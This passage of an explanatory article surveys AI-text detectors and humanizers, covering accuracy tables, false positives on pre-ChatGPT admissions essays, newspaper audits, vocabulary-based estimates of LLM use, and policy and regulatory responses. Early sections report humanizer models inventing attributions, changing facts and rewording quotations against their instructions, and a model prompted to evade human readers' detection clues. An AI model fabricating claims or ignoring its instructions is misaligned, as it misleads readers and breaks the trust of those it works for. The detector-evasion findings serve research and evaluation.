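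A second AI system audited the 31 changes the program had reported and judged 26 of them to be real, but no person checked the labels. The program also misses changes in what a number refers to. One original advised rest "2–3 days before the event", and the rewrite moved this to the day before, but the program counted the 2 as kept because another 2 appeared elsewhere.

Humanizers can also add claims, which this program doesn't count. Jabarian and Imas print several examples. In one, the humanizer attributed general advice on respectful language to a 2017 recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that wasn't in the draft. In another, it changed a failed vote in a state senate to "a recent court loss".

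Humanizers that evaded detectors better did not clearly change more details in the text. Across the 11 products, the rank correlation between keeping details and evading detectors was −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. The two products that evaded detection least still changed details in about half of the texts.

An open humanizer preserved numbers and names better. Wang and colleagues ran four versions of it on passages from US federal agencies, and each version kept at least 97% of the numbers and at least 97% of the names. But each reworded 12–14 of the 18 quotations, most of them statements by named people, although its instructions said to leave quotations unchanged.

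### Human originals and rewrites of the same federal texts

The leaderboard has no human texts to compare with the humanized ones, so it can't measure false positives. Wang and colleagues used the federal passages for this. They had 92 human originals, 38 of them news, speeches and press releases from 2026. Language models rewrote each one in an exaggerated version of typical AI prose, keeping its facts, and the open humanizer then rewrote these drafts. The table gives the AUROC for telling the originals from each kind of rewrite.

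| Detector | AI drafts | Humanized drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Jev is a general-purpose decision model, not an AI-text detector. It takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer. Wang and colleagues asked it whether a person or an AI had written the text.

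On the 2026 passages, which GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had rewritten, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.37 and 0.39. Both rated the human originals as more machine-like than the AI versions. Removing the line breaks lowered the scores further, to 0.31 and 0.30, so layout wasn't the cause.

Wang and colleagues don't know the reason. Agency prose is formulaic, so a scoring model may predict the original wording easily. A rewrite in an unusual style could then look less predictable and more human. Some of the 2026 originals may also have been written with help from AI. Humanizing the drafts made them easier for both detectors to identify, and paraphrasing with DIPPER had a similar effect for several detectors in Shill and Nandi's tests.

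Jev's AUROC is impressive for a model that nobody trained for this task, but Jev isn't ready to be used to judge students' work. At a threshold of 0.5, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on these same passages, it detected 57% of the humanized drafts, while the other four detectors caught 5–20%. Its lead may also be specific to federal prose. In a pilot with 30 texts, where the AI texts came from the leaderboard, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did about as well as Jev.

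Karr and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had another general model, GPT-5 Nano, judge their abstracts. It still caught 70–80% of the AI versions despite the humanizer. But this resistance is of little use, because the model also flagged 47% of the originals from 2013–2015, nearly all of which must have been written without an LLM.

### Experienced human readers

People who know AI writing well may be harder to fool than software. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers to judge nonfiction articles, half by professional journalists and half by AI. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing were confident but did little better than guessing. The five who used them often went on to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

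The last 60 articles, 30 written by humans and 30 by OpenAI's o1-pro, were the hardest. Russell and colleagues asked the five readers which clues they looked for, turned the answers into a guide, and had o1-pro write its articles to avoid those clues. They did not use a commercial humanizer. The table gives the results for all 60 articles.

| Judge | Humanized articles caught | Human articles flagged |
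|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 100% | 0% |
| Single readers | 0–100% | 0–23% |
| Pangram, humanizer version | 97% | 10% |
| Pangram, standard version | 90% | 7% |
| GPTZero | 47% | 3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23% | 3% |
| Binoculars | 7% | 0% |

Each article counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the gap between the readers and Pangram's humanizer version amounts to one missed article and three false flags. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 makes no errors on the 300 articles. They also warn against trusting a public benchmark as a current measure, because a company can train on it.

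The vote worked because the readers noticed different things. One looked for overused names such as "Emily" and "Sarah", another for overused vocabulary, and another for quotations that all sounded alike. On average, a single reader wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human articles. If the readers' errors were independent, three or more of the five would wrongly flag the same article only about 0.2% of the time. The vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, which fits that estimate but is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

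Relying on one reader is much riskier. The reader who caught none of the humanized articles had caught all 30 articles by Claude in an earlier round. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. A teacher with the same habit could guess correctly for a long time and then miss every essay from a new model.

GPT-4o did not match the readers' skill when given their guide. It caught nearly all the ordinary AI articles but only one of the 30 humanized ones.

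Unlike most detectors, human readers can explain a verdict in terms that a student can respond to, but they cost more. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for a vote of five. Checking a 1,000-word essay with Pangram 4 costs 50 cents at the price The Decoder gives. A university could afford a panel for the few essays it means to act on, but it would first have to test how accurate its own readers are.

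## What use in the field shows

Unlike researchers who prepare test texts, teachers and editors usually don't know which texts a model wrote, so nobody can say how often their detector is right. Texts written before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 are an exception. Very few people had a language model write for them before then, so nearly every flag on these texts is a false positive.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

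Isley and colleagues ran this check on essays that applicants to the American master's program submitted in 2020–2022. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives its confidence as low, medium or high. Pangram uses similar labels without a confidence level. For each way of counting flags, the table shows the share of essays flagged and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

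| What counts as a flag | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2021 | Essays, 2022 | Applicants, 2020 | Applicants, 2021 | Applicants, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
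| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI raised GPTZero's false positive rate on the same essays, about tenfold for those from 2020 and 2021 and about fivefold for those from 2022. Pangram had the lowest rate of the detectors compared when only "AI" verdicts counted, but the highest when "mixed" verdicts counted too. A vendor's false positive rate is therefore of little use to a university until it has decided which verdicts it will act on.

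The applicant rates were highest in 2022 under all six definitions. Most of these increases could be due to chance, but Pangram's rise from 7.2% to 11.9% is too large. ChatGPT was released one day before that year's deadline, and Isley and colleagues assume that hardly anyone used it. Some applicants may have used other writing software, in which case a few of the "false" positives were correct.

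File preparation also affected the results. Before the final scoring, the team removed essay questions, headers and formatting left by the software that had converted the documents. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7% of those from all six years), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An office that uploads whole documents might see more false flags than the table shows.

The rates may not apply to other archives either. In their audit of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.10%, including "mixed" verdicts) that three national papers had published before December 2022, compared with 1.4–2.8% of the essays. The gap could be due to the audit's use of an earlier version of Pangram or to the professional editing that newspaper opinion pieces receive.

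Another drawback of published archives is that they can make a detector based on word probabilities look worse than it is on new writing. NPR reports that in late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from a book Shane had published in 2019, and one detector was 98.7% confident that a machine had written a passage. The reason may be the same as when Binoculars flagged the US Constitution, which is that the text was in language models' training data. A trained detector could look better than it is if its makers trained it on the same archive. Private admissions essays should largely avoid both problems.

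### Two detectors on the same newspapers

Russell and colleagues, three of whom worked for Pangram, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 4.0% mixed. To check these labels against a competitor's product, the team ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI, counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI.

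| Pangram's label | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 490 | 10 |
| AI | 108 | 392 |

Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labeled the article AI-generated and GPTZero labeled it human-written. Russell and colleagues suspect that the two products treat mixed text differently, but this can explain only some of the disagreements, because a "mixed" verdict from GPTZero already counted as agreement.

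The disagreements look one-sided partly because half the sample consisted of articles that Pangram had called AI. If the same rates held among all the newspaper articles, both detectors would flag about 41 of every 1,000, Pangram alone about 11 and GPTZero alone about 18, which would reverse the imbalance. The figure for GPTZero alone is very rough because it depends on just ten articles, but the estimates show that two detectors can report similar totals while disagreeing about many of the articles they flag.

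Agreement between the two detectors doesn't prove that either is right. Pangram's false positive rate on the old opinion pieces was about 0.1%. If its rate on local news is similar, only about nine of the 500 articles it called AI were written by people, and GPTZero missed most of the 108.

Two other findings suggest that most of Pangram's flags were correct. The team ran Pangram on about 20,000 articles from the careers of ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles in 2025. It flagged almost none of the articles published before ChatGPT, 15.7% of those from 2023 and 40.4% of those from 2025. If the reporters' natural style had triggered the flags, Pangram should have flagged their older articles too. The team also checked facts by hand and found made-up or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human.

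None of this proves how a particular article was written. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed any use of AI, and the paper includes a disclaimer that it makes no claim about who or what wrote any of them.

### Why nobody can count the misses

Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate on texts written before LLMs existed, but they have no comparable archive for measuring its detection rate in the field. People who altered AI text well enough to pass as human are mixed in with people who wrote unaided, and few of those who used AI will say so.

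This matters for every estimate of how much AI text there is. If p is the true share of AI texts, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share that a detector flags is R = pD + (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives:

p = (R − F) / (D − F)

Field data show what share of texts a detector flags, and an archive of human-written text shows how often it flags human writing by mistake. The share of AI text it catches has to be measured separately. In 2025, GPTZero confidently labelled 29.4% of the admissions essays as AI. With a false positive rate of 0.2%, the true share of AI essays is 29% if GPTZero catches all of them, 37% if it catches 80%, and 59% if it catches 50%.

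Experiments can't settle which D to use, because D depends on what people do to their texts. NPR describes a study from June 2026 in which Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that a person had rewritten from AI material. The Reuters Institute reports a test by Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the digital-deception outlet Indicator, who looked for kinds of writing that Pangram handled badly and built 588 AI texts around them. Pangram classified 86% of them as human. Nobody knows what proportions of the people who use AI for admissions essays are careless, careful or determined to evade detection.

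Without the missing number, even the direction of a trend can be unclear. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays that GPTZero classified as AI or mixed rose from 45.4% to 53.7%, while Pangram's share for the same essays fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Applicants may have switched to models or methods that Pangram detected less well, or GPTZero may have begun to overcount, but the data don't show which.

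Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that international applicants had a higher false positive rate, so false flags probably don't explain the gap. But if domestic applicants rework a model's draft more thoroughly, GPTZero would miss more of their AI use, and the gap would overstate the difference in use between the groups.

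Missed AI text usually makes estimates of AI use too low, but where AI use is rare, false positives can push them up. At the three national papers, Pangram flagged 0.71% of articles outside the opinion pages. With a false positive rate of 0.10%, about one in seven of those flags would be wrong. False positives matter less for higher estimates, such as the one in *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), where Pangram labelled about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated. The larger unknown in that estimate is how much AI text Pangram missed.

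### Counting words across a whole literature

Researchers can also estimate AI use without a detector, by tracking how often certain words appear. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic. They took 15.1 million abstracts from the PubMed database and measured the share that contained each word in each year. They then used the 2021 and 2022 shares to project each word's share for 2024, and subtracted the projection from the actual share.

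"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but more common words are more useful for estimating the amount of AI use. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that a model had processed at least 5.2% of them. Combining words raises this minimum to 13.6% for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4% for a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "across". Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5%. By comparison, the same method gave an excess of only 6.9% for the four main COVID words in 2021.

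New topics also change vocabulary, but nearly all the new words in 2024 were stylistic, whereas those in the pandemic years were nearly all related to content, such as "remdesivir".

The 13.5% is a minimum for two reasons. Some processed abstracts contain none of the words, and others would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for the second. If O is the observed share of papers with a marker word and E the expected share, then the share that a model processed is at least:

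(O − E) / (1 − E) = 1 − (1 − O) / (1 − E)

The right-hand side compares the number of papers that lack the word with the number that should lack it. In December 2025, 67% of abstracts should have lacked "these", but only 50% did. That was a quarter fewer than expected, so a model had processed at least 25% of all abstracts.

If the set of words is large enough, almost every paper processed by a model contains at least one of them, so the minimum comes close to the true value. In simulations with known answers, the estimate was within two percentage points. From about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that a model helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the December figure is 89%. A paper counts even if its authors used a model on only one part, so this figure is not the share of text that models wrote. For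 random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The weak point is E, which assumes that the writing habits of 2018–2022 continued to 2025. Suppose 20% of papers would normally lack every marker word and only 2% now do. The estimate of LLM use is then 90%. If people have picked up the words from reading AI text, so that only 10% of unaided papers would lack them all, the estimate is too high and the correct figure is 80%. The estimate can also be too low. If real use is 90% but authors who use a model delete enough marker words that 4% of papers lack them all, the estimate drops to 80%.

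There is good evidence that some writers avoid words associated with LLMs. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv in April 2024, just after researchers had pointed them out. "Significant", which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline began too early to be explained by the release of GPT-4o in May, which other researchers had credited. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found a similar split in full papers, where "delve" fell in 2025 while "underscore" continued to rise. It lists authors' caution and changes in the models as possible reasons.

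Holzwarth and colleagues expect changes in people's own vocabulary to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing. They also point out that over 70% of researchers surveyed by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing. That makes a figure far below their estimate hard to believe, although a survey doesn't measure the same thing as a count of papers.

Word counts can reveal editing that barely changes a detector's scores. Geng and Trotta ran Binoculars on the first 1,000 arXiv abstracts of each year from 2018 to 2025, and its average score didn't change, even though the vocabulary did. But like other estimates for whole collections, word counts can't show which abstracts a model processed.

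### Accusations, policies and an advertising case

Detectors, unlike word counts, flag individual people's writing. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland student, Ailsa Ostovitz, whose mother met with teachers that November about accusations that Ostovitz had used AI for schoolwork. Mike Perkins, who researches academic integrity at British University Vietnam, told NPR that the tools are "not fit for purpose". School districts from Utah to Alabama were nonetheless spending thousands of dollars on them.

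The harm to professional writers can be hard to establish. Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter whose sample several detectors flagged, believes she lost a book proposal because of the result. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words, has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, said in May 2026 that detectors had created an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts".

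Vanderbilt dropped Turnitin's detector in 2023, and the University of Calgary (2025) does not encourage detectors, citing privacy and false positives. The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI-written essays but never screened for them. After seeing the results, it overhauled its admissions process.

Publishing platforms are starting to use detectors more widely. The newsletter platform Substack turned on AI detection on 21 July 2026 and added a button for it to posts, according to the newsletter Late to the Future. Straight Arrow's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* reports that the company's chief executive admits the tool is imperfect. Any reader can use the button and draw a conclusion at once, whereas a school can keep a doubtful score private while it investigates.

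Regulators have so far targeted vendors' claims about their detectors. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate on all types of text (Federal Register, 2025). According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, which is close to guessing.

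The FTC later approved the final order 3–0. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives the date as 28 August 2025. The order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about a detector's effectiveness, notify customers and report on its compliance. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a company may still sell a poor detector if it describes the product honestly. The order also doesn't cover how schools should treat a flag.

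### Screening or accusing

One argument for detectors is the volume of text that editors have to check. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to stop accepting them for a time. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't run detectors on submissions but told NPR that they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. Where AI text is common, most flags from a good detector will also be right. If the earlier false positive rate of GPTZero's strictest setting still held, fewer than one in 100 of its flags on the 2025 essays would be wrong.

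People still suspect AI use when they have no detector. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. The officers' AUROC against those labels was only 0.70, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected. In real admissions, where the office had no detector scores, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point drop in the chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants. The applicants may have differed in ways the data didn't capture, but readers seem to have penalized AI use based on fairly poor guesses, and a good detector would be more accurate.

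The argument against detectors starts with the risk to honest writers, which is no lower because most other flags are correct. At GPTZero's average false positive rate of 0.8%, about five of 600 honest applicants would have an essay flagged. They would find the score hard to dispute. Someone accused of copying a source can compare the two texts, but a detector provides no source, and a student who wrote alone may have no witness or drafts.

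Human review is the usual response, and how much it helps depends on what the reviewer looks at. A reviewer who knows the detector's score and only rereads the essay adds little independent evidence, particularly if they are no better at spotting AI than the admissions officers were. Mantzarlis suggests that an editor compare the text with the reporter's older work, ask about the writing process and request the document history. This evidence can clear a person as well as count against them. Even so, the Reuters Institute concludes that in most cases it will be impossible to know for sure.

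Mantzarlis considers Pangram "probably a pretty solid tool" for measuring AI use across thousands of articles but is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. Mantzarlis sees a problem in vendors' dependence on large institutions that pay to use the scores for important decisions.

Detector errors would do less harm if the consequences were milder. ProudlyHuman, an Australian-founded service that certifies human work partly by running several detectors, tells unsuccessful applicants only that it could not confirm human authorship, and they can appeal. Clarke's rule for magazines is that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation, but a writer who receives an ordinary rejection may never learn that a detector was involved, and so cannot show that it was wrong.
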